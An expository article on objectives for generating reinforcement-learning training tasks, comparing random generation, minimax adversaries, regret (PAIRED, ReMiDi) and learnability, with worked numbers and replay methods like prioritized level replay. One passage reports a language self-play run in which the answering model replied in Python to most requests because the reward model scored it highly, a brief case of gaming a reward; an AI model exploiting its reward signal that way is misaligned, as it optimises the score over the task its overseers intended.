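# Regret and Learnability Objectives for Generating Training Tasks That Are Neither Unsolvable nor Trivial

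## How a task generator fails in two directions

Automatic task generation is a family of machine learning methods in which one program makes or selects training tasks for another. The first program is the generator (also called the adversary, teacher, proposer, challenger or conjecturer), and the second is the learner (also called the student, protagonist, solver or responder). Both usually improve by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more. The return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, though many set-ups count later rewards slightly less.

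A task generator's reward is harder to define than the learner's, which usually depends only on whether the learner reached the goal. The generator's reward should be high for tasks worth training on, but the obvious choices fill the training set with tasks that the learner can never do or already does every time. Researchers have proposed two main alternatives. Regret is the gap between the best return achievable on a task and the return the learner gets. Learnability is a score such as p(1-p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed.

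*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trains a learner in mazes built on a grid with 169 free tiles inside a border. The generator places the learner, then the goal, then takes 50 turns at placing wall tiles. The learner has to find the goal while seeing only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid. If it reaches the goal at step M of an allowed T, it receives a reward of 1 - 0.9·M/T, so arriving at step 50 of 250 gives 0.82. If it never reaches the goal, it receives 0. A task in a simulated world like this one is also called a level, and unsupervised environment design is the automatic choice of such a world's free parameters, which here are the positions of the objects.

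For a language model, the task might be the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" A verifier, a program that checks answers, returns 1 if the model's final answer is 24 and 0 otherwise. If six of eight attempts are correct, the observed pass rate is 0.75. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average return on a task equals its pass rate p. In the maze the two differ slightly, because a slow success earns less reward than a quick one.

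### Random tasks

The simplest generator, domain randomization, draws the task parameters at random and ignores the learner. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes it as assigning every level the same utility. With equal utilities, there are no better levels to search for.

In the maze, random placement scatters at most 50 wall tiles over 169 positions. A corridor needs many tiles in a line with gaps in the right places, which random placement almost never produces. The resulting levels are open floor with some scattered walls, and the learner can cross most of the floor in a nearly straight line. Dennis and colleagues tested their learners on mazes that a person had designed. In one of them, Labyrinth, the learners trained on random levels solved none of the trials.

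Random generation can also produce mostly impossible tasks. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated point to move to goals in a space of up to six dimensions. The point could not enter most of the space, and in the six-dimensional version it could reach only about 0.00023 of the volume, so nearly all goals drawn uniformly were impossible. Whether random generation errs towards trivial or impossible tasks depends on how the designer laid out the parameters. Because it ignores what the learner can currently do, a mix that happens to suit a beginner stays the same after the beginner has improved.

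### A generator rewarded for failure

The natural correction is to reward the generator when the learner does badly. A minimax adversary does this by using the negative of the learner's average return as its reward. The idea comes from robust control, where it makes sense because an engineer wants a controller that keeps working in the worst conditions it will meet. It works as long as the designer can guarantee that the learner can succeed in every setting the adversary can choose.

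Without a guarantee that tasks are solvable, the generator is rewarded for making impossible ones. No task scores higher than one with a pass rate of 0, and such tasks are easy to build in a maze. Four wall tiles seal off the goal, or two if it is in a corner. A long, solvable labyrinth takes dozens of carefully placed tiles, can at best match that score, and scores lower if the learner solves it even once. The search therefore finds sealed goals early and keeps producing them. Dennis and colleagues trained a generator on this reward, and it produced mazes with unreachable goals. Learners trained on its mazes solved 10% of trials in Labyrinth and none in Maze, both hand-designed tests.

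The same team ran a version with a simulated hopping robot, where the adversary applied extra torque to the robot's joints. Over 300 iterations, they raised the cap on the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. After that, no constraint remained. The robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

Impossible tasks waste time and, worse, can distort which behaviour looks best. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two policies (rules for choosing actions) and two environments. Policy A scores 0 in both. Policy B scores 100 in the first and -1 in the second, where neither policy can succeed. If policies are judged by their worst score, A ranks higher because its worst score is 0 and B's is -1, even though A never succeeds.

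A minimax generator for a language model behaves somewhat better than the maze results suggest. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model both to write instructions and to answer them. For each instruction, the writing role earned the negative of the answers' average score. After 500 iterations, a sample instruction asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, one asked for steps to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank, a request no one can seriously fulfil. Even so, the pure minimax version won 40.1% of comparisons against the original model, compared with 40.9% for reinforcement learning on Alpaca, a ready-made set of instructions.

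It may have held up for at least two reasons. A reward model graded the answers on a scale, so there was no clean equivalent of a sealed goal, and a penalty for drifting away from the original model kept the writing role's text meaningful. Kuba and colleagues report that some runs still decayed into "adversarial nonsense", with the answering role replying in Python to most requests because the reward model happened to score Python highly. They added a separate reward for quality to stop this.

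### Why the learner gets nothing from either end

The waste is easiest to see in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common way to train language models against a verifier. The model answers the same question several times, say eight. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

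Suppose one answer in eight is right.

- The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125.
- The standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331.
- The correct answer gets (1 - 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65.
- Each wrong answer gets (0 - 0.125)/0.331 ≈ -0.38.

The seven small pushes away from the wrong answers add up to the size of the one large push towards the correct answer. (Software that computes the standard deviation with a divisor of 7 instead of 8 gives +2.47 and -0.35.) Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, write the general case as +√(wrong/right) for a correct answer and -√(right/wrong) for a wrong one. They also point out that the verifier checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question gets the same +2.65 as a sound derivation.

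If all eight answers fail, every reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so no answer differs from the mean. The same happens if all eight succeed, because every reward is 1 and the mean is 1. In both cases the formula is strictly zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual implementations in setting the advantage to 0. The model has generated eight full answers and learns nothing from their rewards. Training often includes a separate term that pulls the model back towards its starting point, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that this term still acts on such a group.

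Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that GRPO's update on one question equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the contrast between its correct and wrong answers. The standard deviation is 0.5 when four of eight answers are right, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when none or all are. Although a lone correct answer is itself weighted heavily, its question therefore changes the model less than an evenly split one would, if the contrast is the same.

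The attempts in a group can also all succeed or all fail by chance. If the model solves a question with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1-p)^G over G attempts. For a question it solves one time in ten, that is about 43% at G = 8. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems on which Llama-3.1-8B had made 64 attempts each. The model never solved 4.0% of them and always solved 7.2%, but at eight attempts per question 44% of the problems would give no update. People wrote or collected these problems, so no generator was pushing them towards being unsolvable or trivial. A minimax adversary that succeeded completely would raise the figure to 100%.

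Discarding the unanimous groups helps only partly, because the model has already made the attempts. A variant named DAPO discards them and draws other questions until the batch is full, so every update contains some training signal. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 questions, this took 3.5 times as much sampling, but each question was a single adjustable number, so the figure is only a rough guide to a real model.

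There is less evidence from real training runs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* describes a GRPO run on 30 prompts that showed no learning until the set grew to 1,000. The paper attributes this to each prompt being repeated about 80 times and soon giving identical rewards, but it doesn't report the share of groups in which every attempt got the same reward. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of -0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance across checkpoints. This fits the argument, but it is weak evidence on its own because a weaker model fails more problems whatever the cause of its weakness.

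Maze learners mostly don't use GRPO. Many train with a second network that predicts the return, and the learner updates on the difference between the predicted and actual return. The result on a sealed maze is much the same as with GRPO, because the prediction settles at 0, which matches the return and leaves no difference to learn from. A maze the learner always solves isn't entirely wasted, since the learner can still earn more by reaching the goal faster. However, Rutherford and colleagues judge that levels the learner has mastered add little or nothing to its abilities.

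### Six tasks to score

We can compare generator rewards using six example tasks. The minimax adversary's score below is 1-p, which ranks tasks in the same order as negative return when success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0.

| Task | Example | Pass rate p | Minimax score 1-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: impossible | A maze with walls on all four sides of the goal | 0 | 1 |
| B: solvable, but the learner has never solved it | A maze with one long winding route to the goal | 0 | 1 |
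| C: the learner solves it 1 time in 10 | A hard competition problem | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D: the learner solves it half the time | A problem with one step that often goes wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E: the learner always solves it | "What is 7 + 5?" | 1 | 0 |
| F: ambiguous, with no right answer | "What is 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2)?" | undefined | undefined |

The minimax score ties A and B for the top rank. The learner scores zero on every attempt at either task, so no number of failed attempts can distinguish them. That takes information from outside the learner's own record. The distinction matters because B may become the best task in the set once the learner has improved on easier mazes, while A will never be useful.

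On F, the learner answers 1 half the time and 9 half the time, depending on whether it groups the 2 with the bracket. F has no single correct answer, so it has no pass rate. If an answer key listed either number, the measured pass rate would be 0.5, the same as D's.

### Two forerunners

Two groups had working answers to the problem by 2017. Florensa and colleagues used the pass rate directly. They trained the learner on "goals of intermediate difficulty", those it reached at least 10% and at most 90% of the time. This is a frontier band, a target range of pass rates away from 0 and 1. The lower bound excludes goals that the learner never reaches, since these give it no reward to learn from. The upper bound keeps the generator from repeatedly returning to a handful of goals that the learner has already mastered.

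A generator network then learned to produce goals inside the band, using the previous round's success rates as labels. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, only about 20% of the generated goals were in the band at any time, but the robot still learned faster than it did on goals drawn uniformly. A version that ignored the labels did worse. The paper reports that any lower bound under 0.25 and any upper bound over 0.75 gave basically the same result. On the six tasks, a band from 0.1 to 0.9 keeps C and D and drops B as well as A.

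*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) deals with impossible tasks differently, by making the generator perform each task first. The generator, Alice, and the learner, Bob, are two policies that take turns controlling the same body. Alice moves around, changes things, and stops. Bob must then either put everything back as it was or, if the world resets, repeat what Alice did. Bob's reward falls with the time he takes. Alice's reward is proportional to max(0, t_B - t_A), where t_B is Bob's time and t_A is her own.

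Suppose an episode lasts at most 30 steps, and when Bob fails, his time counts as all the steps Alice left. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob fails, Alice earns 25 - 5 = 20. If Alice takes 12 steps and Bob fails, Alice earns 18 - 12 = 6. If Bob matches Alice's time, Alice earns nothing. Alice's best choice is therefore the shortest available B, the simplest task that Bob cannot yet complete. In a toy hallway, the team also tried an Alice that moved at random. This helped Bob at the very start but later held him back, because random steps seldom lead far, so Bob never saw a long trip.

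Florensa and colleagues tested an adaptation of this scheme on the four-legged robot. Without counting the extra attempts that Alice needs, it beat uniform sampling but did worse than their band. The scheme is also more limited in where it applies. Alice's demonstration proves a task possible only in a world that is nearly reversible, where Bob can undo what she did, or in one that resets, where he can start from the same place. Alice can also only set tasks within the existing world and can't change it, for example by moving a wall.

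## Training a generator on regret: PAIRED

Regret is the best achievable return minus the learner's own, so calculating it requires the best achievable return, which the minimax score leaves out. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the best achievable return is 1 on every solvable task, however hard, and 0 on an impossible one.

| Task | Best possible return | Learner's average return | Regret |
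|---|---|---|---|
| A: impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: solvable, never solved | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: solved 1 time in 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D: solved half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E: always solved | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These scores match the minimax scores except that A drops from 1 to 0. On any solvable task, regret is 1-p. A generator rewarded for regret therefore gets nothing for a sealed maze, but it gets the highest reward for B, which the learner has never solved and can't yet learn from. F has no score because a question with no right answer has no best return.

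The "best possible return" column is the hardest to fill in. In a maze, a short program can find the shortest path to the goal and calculate the best return exactly. Nobody has such a program for a robot walking over rough ground, where training is supposed to find the best policy for each level.

### A second learner as the yardstick

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), estimates the best return by training a second learner. The adversary is the generator, and the protagonist is the learner that the designer wants to keep. The antagonist is another learner of the same design, trained, like the generator, to increase the regret score. Each round of training has five steps.

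1. The generator builds a level. In the maze it sees the whole grid, the number of the current turn and a list of random numbers, which lets it build a different maze each time.
2. The learner and the antagonist each make several attempts at that level.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the learner's average return.
4. The generator receives this estimate as its reward, once for the whole level.
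5. The antagonist trains to raise the estimate and the learner trains to lower it.

Neither learner can affect the other's return, so in step 5 each can only improve its own. Dennis and colleagues therefore also tried training both on the ordinary maze reward. The learners then solved longer mazes, perhaps because the other agent's luck no longer added noise to their rewards. The version trained on regret still did well on unfamiliar mazes and produced the test results below.

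On a sealed maze, both agents score 0, so the generator earns 0. On task B, the generator's reward depends on how well the antagonist does. Suppose each agent makes four attempts, and the antagonist scores 0, 0, 1 and 0 while the learner scores 0 every time. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the learner's average, or 1 − 0 = 1, which equals the true regret. Using the antagonist's average instead would give 0.25.

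If the antagonist fails all four times, the estimate is 0 - 0 = 0, the same as for A, and the eight attempts don't distinguish a hard maze from a sealed one. An antagonist that solves B a quarter of the time has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. If it solves B once in a hundred attempts, the chance falls to 4%.

### Why the generator starts with easy tasks

If every success earns the same reward, all tasks that the learner always fails and the antagonist solves have the same regret. In the maze, however, the reward for success is 1 - 0.9·M/T, so a quicker success earns more.

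With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist gets a reward of 0.93 for crossing a short maze in 20 steps and 0.57 for crossing a winding one in 120. If the learner always fails both mazes, its average reward is 0 on each, so the generator gets a higher reward for the short one. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, has the same effect. At the discount factor that Dennis and colleagues used, 0.995 per step, a reward 20 steps away keeps 90% of its value, while one 120 steps away keeps 55%.

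Once the learner can cross the short maze in 25 steps, it scores 0.91 there and the regret falls to about 0.02. The generator now gets far more reward from the winding maze. It has to find harder tasks to keep getting reward, and this produces a curriculum without anyone setting a difficulty schedule. Alice had a similar incentive in the self-play scheme of Sukhbaatar and colleagues.

The argument only compares tasks that the learner fails every time. If the learner crosses the short maze on half its attempts, its average reward there is about 0.46 and the regret is about 0.47, which is less than the 0.57 for the winding maze that it never solves. The generator then gets more reward for proposing the winding maze, although only the short maze gives the learner both successes and failures to learn from. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment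 Design*, credit Gur and colleagues with describing such situations in 2021, where regret rewards a generator for levels too hard for the learner to learn from.

### Two theorems and their conditions

A minimax regret policy has the smallest possible maximum regret across all levels. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a rule for making choices when the probabilities are unknown. Dennis and colleagues prove one theorem about the rule and another about when PAIRED finds a policy that satisfies it.

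Their success theorem has three assumptions:

- Every return counts as either a success or a failure.
- Returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.
- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Every minimax regret policy then succeeds on all those levels too. The reliable policy has regret of at most the spread in returns within a class, which is smaller than the gap between classes. A policy that fails a solvable level has regret of at least that gap, so its worst-case regret is larger than the reliable policy's and it can't be a minimax regret policy.

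In the earlier example, one policy scores 0 in both environments and the other scores 100 and -1. Their worst regrets are 100 and 1, so minimax regret selects the second policy, which sometimes succeeds. Minimax regret can also select a reliable policy that averaging would reject. Suppose one policy scores 75 in each of five environments, while five others each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one. If 75 counts as a success, only the first policy always succeeds. Random sampling favours the others because they average 80, but minimax regret favours the first because its worst regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others.

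The maze reward breaks the second assumption. A success on the last permitted step earns 0.1 and a very fast one earns nearly 1, so the spread among successes is about 0.9, while the gap between failure and the slowest success is only 0.1. Giving every success the same reward would meet the condition but remove the generator's incentive to start with short mazes. A small bonus for speed preserves that incentive and still meets the condition, as long as the slowest success earns more than half as much as the fastest after any discounting.

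PAIRED's equilibrium theorem assumes that the three players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing only its own policy. It also assumes that the generator and the antagonist are jointly a best response to the learner, meaning that they couldn't raise the regret even by changing their policies together. Under both assumptions, the learner plays a minimax regret policy.

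The joint condition matters because the game can reach an equilibrium too early. For example, the generator might build only easy mazes, which both agents solve, while neither agent can solve B. If only the generator changes, by building B, the antagonist fails there and the regret is still 0. If only the antagonist changes, by learning to solve B, it gains nothing because B never comes up. Neither can gain without the other changing too, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the learner's true regret on B is 1.

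Dennis and colleagues give a weaker result for games like this. In any Nash equilibrium, coordinated or not, the learner does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, because it could always copy the antagonist's policy. In the example, both score 0 on B, so the result holds but guarantees little. It would guarantee much more with a capable antagonist. Both results also assume that the game has reached equilibrium, which may never happen when several agents are trained against each other.

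### The 2020 experiments

Dennis and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, then ran each learner ten times on each test maze. The learners had never seen these mazes.

| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 trials, and the ten trials from one run share the same learner, so a single good run could account for the minimax adversary's 10%. PAIRED's lead also appeared only on mazes with long routes. The methods performed about the same on a simple four-room layout, which a learner can usually cross in a nearly straight line. The team chose training settings using validation mazes that included a different labyrinth, so the test mazes were slightly less unfamiliar than they sound, although every method got the same tuning.

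The generated mazes fit the explanation. PAIRED's generator began with short paths and few walls, and path length and the number of walls both increased during training. Learners trained with PAIRED solved longer mazes than learners trained with the other methods.

In the hopping-robot test, where the minimax adversary had driven the reward to zero, PAIRED's generator applied the same torques to the learner and the antagonist. The task stayed feasible because a torque that made hopping impossible would have made both agents fail and given the generator no reward. The PAIRED learner also coped better when the team later changed the robot's mass and the friction.

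Later comparisons have been less favourable to PAIRED. In *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024), Chung, Lee and colleagues found that PAIRED's mean solve rate on 12 mazes was 8% below that of random generation. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that the two perform very similarly in standard mazes. The training conditions differ from those in 2020, so these results don't refute the original figures, but they suggest that random levels are a much stronger competitor than the original score of 0% implied.

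### An antagonist that can't do the task

PAIRED uses the antagonist because, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes, the true optimal agent is rarely obtainable. The antagonist starts out untrained and learns from the same levels as the learner. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on hard but feasible settings, both agents fail at first, so the estimated regret is 0 and neither the score nor the antagonist improves.

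If the antagonist lacks a skill, the generator may not build the levels that would teach it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* also tested PAIRED in mazes with a key. An antagonist that hasn't learned to use the key fails any level that needs it, so the generator gets little reward for building one. Without such levels, neither agent practices using keys. When the test mazes required a key, the learner performed extremely poorly.

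While designing the generator, Dennis and colleagues tried a version that moved across the grid square by square, choosing whether to place the start, the goal, a wall or nothing at each. They think that an untrained generator with these controls mostly made impossible mazes, which left no regret to learn from. The average solved path was about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 for the design they kept. They advise checking that a generator acting at random can produce feasible tasks.

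A weak antagonist also reorders the tasks that it can sometimes solve. Suppose it is exactly as good as the learner, so that both solve a task with probability p. Over four attempts, the antagonist's best return is 1 with probability 1-(1-p)⁴, and the expected estimate is

1 - (1-p)⁴ - p.

This gives 0.24 for C and 0.44 for D, the reverse of their true order. With two attempts instead of four, it becomes

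1 - (1-p)² - p = p(1-p),

which is the learnability score. When the two agents are evenly matched, then, PAIRED rewards its generator for something much closer to learnability than to regret. That may be a better target for immediate learning, but the minimax regret guarantee doesn't apply to it.

One remedy is a stronger antagonist. Dennis and colleagues tried a population of agents, estimating regret as the best return minus the average. They also tried a flexible version with two agents, where whichever did better on a level counted as the antagonist. Both versions beat the minimax adversary and random levels but did worse than ordinary PAIRED. The team suspects that the generator can't coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing, which would violate the joint condition in their theorem.

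A more direct remedy is FARR, a 2022 method by Lanier and colleagues, which trains a fresh policy to solve each setting before scoring it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* objects to the amount of training this requires. With a fixed budget, estimating each setting more accurately means scoring fewer settings and making far fewer updates to the learner.

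### Generators that are hard to train

*AI Finds A Way* raises a different objection, that the generator gets more reward by helping the antagonist than by setting a fair test for both agents. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, observed this in a car-racing simulator where the generator defined each track by placing 12 control points. It found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the learner could not, and after about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler. After 5 million steps, the learner still couldn't drive simple round tracks, which the antagonist handled easily.

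The generator was doing what PAIRED trains it to do, proposing the easiest tasks that the learner failed. But the learner didn't learn them, so the regret stayed high and the objective didn't push the generator to propose anything else.

The maze generator was also hard to train because it has to place a whole maze, setting more than 169 parameters, before it receives any reward, and that reward depends on two agents that keep changing. Mediratta and colleagues found that the generator often settled on a narrow set of designs too early. They added an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator for varying its choices, and gave a similar bonus to the two agents. They also tried behavioural cloning, which trains the learner to imitate the antagonist's actions in addition to learning from its own rewards. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the learner.

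They tested these changes on 12 mazes after training on levels with a budget of 25 walls, using five seeds and 100 trials per seed. They also compared the results with Robust PLR, which draws levels at random and keeps those with high estimated regret.

| Method | Mean solve rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with one-way cloning | 18% |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
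| PAIRED with entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 39% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Cloning helped in these mazes only when the generator kept its levels varied. In car racing, the entropy bonus with two-way cloning did best and beat Robust PLR on unseen tracks. In mazes with 0 to 60 walls, the entropy bonus worked best without cloning. These results are a reason to try the entropy bonus first, but cloning would need to be tested in each new environment. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) gives the changing agents and the late reward as reasons to select existing levels instead of training a generator.

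Chung and colleagues also use a learned generator, but theirs is a diffusion model that isn't trained by reinforcement learning. A diffusion model is a network that turns random noise into a finished example by removing a little noise at a time. The generator is trained on 10 million random mazes before the learner starts training. After that, each step of noise removal also nudges the unfinished maze towards higher estimated regret.

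To calculate the nudge, another network, the environment critic, predicts the range of returns the learner would get on a level. The regret estimate is the average of the best few predicted returns minus the overall average. The method is meant to sample each level with probability proportional to exp(ω × regret), where the designer sets the strength ω. At ω = 0, it produces the random mazes again. At ω = 3, a level with a regret of 0.9 is about 15 times as likely as one with no regret, but the generator still makes both.

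The learner solved 85% of trials across the 12 test mazes with guidance and 63% without it, about the same as with random levels. The best competing method, ACCEL, which edits existing levels, solved 72%. These runs used equal numbers of simulator steps, but ACCEL spends some of its steps scoring levels without learning from them. When Chung and colleagues halved their own method's steps to allow for this, it also solved 72%.

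In a test with a two-legged walker, random terrain was far too hard for the learner, and the guided generator made the terrain easier as training went on. It was the only method whose training levels gave the learner returns above zero. But the critic estimates the best return from the learner's own results, so it cannot directly detect that a task is solvable if the learner has never solved it. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between this estimate and the true regret has no tight bound, and that training may not converge.

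### Regret that no learner can remove

Training on regret can stop being useful even when regret is measured exactly. Beukman and colleagues explain this with a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right branch. The goal is in one branch, but the learner can't see which, so the two versions of the maze look identical. The learner gets a reward of 1 for choosing correctly and -1 for choosing wrongly.

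A learner that always turns left has a regret of 0 on one version and 2 on the other. One that chooses at random averages a return of 0, so its regret is 1 on both versions. No policy has a lower worst-case regret. This remaining regret is irreducible because doing better would require knowing where the goal is, and the learner cannot observe that.

Suppose the generator can also build ordinary mazes, on which regret is never more than 0.9. The T-mazes give it more reward, so it ends up building each of their two versions half the time and no ordinary mazes. The learner has met the minimax regret standard, since its largest regret is 1, even if it can't solve any ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Two copies of task F with different answer keys, 1 in one and 9 in the other, would have the same effect. Each copy has a best return of 1, but the learner can't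 average more than 0.5 across the pair.

PAIRED's estimate also has this problem. If the antagonist also guesses in the T-maze, its best result in four attempts is +1 about 94% of the time. The estimated regret then averages 0.875, even though the antagonist has no information that the learner lacks.

To test this, Beukman and colleagues made half of all newly drawn levels T-mazes and gave Robust PLR the exact regret, calculated from shortest paths. It ended up training almost entirely on T-mazes, and its learner did poorly on ordinary mazes. They also built a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. When the learner can see which lever is correct, the reward is +1 for the correct lever and -1 for any other, so regret is at most 2. When it can't, the rewards and penalties are ten times larger, and even the best guesser has a regret of 19.7. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the hidden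 version, and its learner then failed when the correct lever was visible.

Beukman and colleagues propose fixing this by playing the regret game in rounds. In the first round, the learner reaches minimax regret in the usual way. The method then freezes the learner's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels chosen in that round, removes those levels, and starts again with the rest. In the example, the learner first settles on guessing in T-mazes. The next round contains only ordinary mazes, where its behaviour can still improve. They prove that the worst-case regret over all levels stays as low as before, and that no round increases the largest regret among the remaining levels. They call the resulting standard Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, and their algorithm for it ReMiDi.

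ReMiDi changes behaviour only in situations that the earlier rounds could never produce, because minimising worst-case regret afresh in every situation can ruin the overall guarantee. Suppose a level is either red or blue, and the learner sees a clue that is right 99% of the time before betting $100 on the colour. Following the clue gives an average regret of $2 on either kind of level. If the learner restarts the calculation after seeing the clue, both colours are still possible, so it minimises worst-case regret by betting at random, which raises its average regret to $100.

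ReMiDi did better than Robust PLR in both the T-maze and lever experiments, and it played the visible lever game perfectly. An experiment with simulated robots mixed ordinary walking levels with levels where the robot gained or lost 10,000 depending on whether it chose the right action, which it had no way to know. A four-legged robot trained with ReMiDi averaged a return of 257 at walking, while one trained with Robust PLR averaged -50.

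The proofs assume that each round reaches equilibrium, but the experiments run each round for a fixed time. The algorithm also has to determine which situations earlier levels could have produced, which is easy in these simulators but may not be elsewhere. Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to contain irreducible regret, and they say it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, in some of which one policy can do well on every level. They also think the rough regret estimates in current use make stagnation less likely, so it may become more common as the estimates improve.

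## Selecting and editing levels by estimated regret: prioritized level replay and ACCEL

PAIRED trains a network to build levels, and many of its difficulties come from training that network. In a simpler approach, a program draws levels at random, runs the learner on each one and scores the attempt. It stores the levels with the highest scores and gives them to the learner again. This generator needs no training, so its choice of levels can change as soon as the scores do.

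### Storing levels and replaying them

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) presents PLR, a method developed for games whose simulator builds a different level from each number it receives. PLR can't control what the simulator builds. It only needs to be able to return to a level, which it does by storing the number. Each training episode has four steps.

1. The program decides at random whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
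2. It draws a new level from the simulator or picks a stored one, favouring levels with high scores and levels that it hasn't used recently.
3. The learner plays the level and trains on the attempt.
4. The program scores the attempt and records the score and the time of the visit.

The original score is based on the learner's value function, the second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. At each step, the program compares this prediction with an estimate of the return based on what happened next. The score, called the L1 value loss, is the average absolute difference between the two. The errors shrink on levels that the learner always fails or always solves, but stay large on levels it sometimes solves, because no single prediction fits both outcomes.

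To turn scores into probabilities, the program ranks the stored levels. The level at rank k gets a weight of (1/k)^(1/β), and its score share is its weight divided by the total. A smaller β concentrates more of the probability on the top ranks. Each level also has a staleness share, proportional to the number of episodes since its last visit. The two combine as

chance of replay = (1 - ρ) × score share + ρ × staleness share,

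where the designer sets ρ between 0 and 1. With four stored levels and both β and ρ at 0.3, the calculation looks like this:

| Level | Score | Episodes since last visit | Score share | Staleness share | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.30 | 1 | 88% | 5% | 63% |
| X | 0.20 | 4 | 9% | 20% | 12% |
| Y | 0.05 | 5 | 2% | 25% | 9% |
| Z | 0.00 | 10 | 1% | 50% | 16% |

Level Z has a higher chance than X or Y even though its score is 0. That score is ten episodes old, and the learner may since have improved enough to solve the level. Without the staleness term, the program would rarely replay Z and update its score. In the experiments, PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used both terms. The best setting for those games was β = 0.1, which gives the top-ranked level 1,024 times the weight of the second, so most of the variety at any moment came from the staleness term.

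If the supply of levels is unlimited, the program keeps a buffer of fixed size. When the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest chance of replay if the new level has a higher score. In the table, a new level scoring 0.10 would replace Y. Z has a lower score than Y but would stay, because it has not been played recently and so has a higher chance of replay.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel tested PLR on Procgen, a collection of 16 video games, with 200 training levels per game. On unseen levels, the average return was 28% higher than with uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 games. UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the learner's images during training, raised the return by 30% alone and by 76% combined with PLR. In a separate set of obstructed mazes, a learner using PLR on 6,000 levels did better on test levels than one sampling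 uniformly from about 4 billion. PLR took a while to help there, and in the run whose sampling the team plotted, it began to favour harder mazes only after about 4,000 updates.

The replay rule has changed little since. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) both describe the same combination of scores and staleness.

### Two regret scores that need only one learner

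An unexpected failure raises the L1 value loss as much as an unexpected success does, so the loss doesn't measure regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) replaced this loss with two scores meant to approximate regret without PAIRED's antagonist. Both use V(s), the return that the value function predicts from situation s.

Positive value loss measures how far the return exceeded the prediction at each step. It counts a shortfall as 0 and averages over the steps. The prediction error at step t is

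δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The score is then

positive value loss = average over t of max(δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, 0).

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later errors count.

Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the predictions with R_max, the highest return that the learner has ever had on that level:

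MaxMC = average over t of (R_max - V(s_t)).

Suppose an episode lasts three steps, and the learner reaches the goal on the last one for a reward of 0.8. The value function predicted returns of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 at the three steps, and the learner's best earlier return on this level was 0.9. If γ and λ are both 1, the sum of the errors from any step onwards is the actual return minus the prediction at that step.

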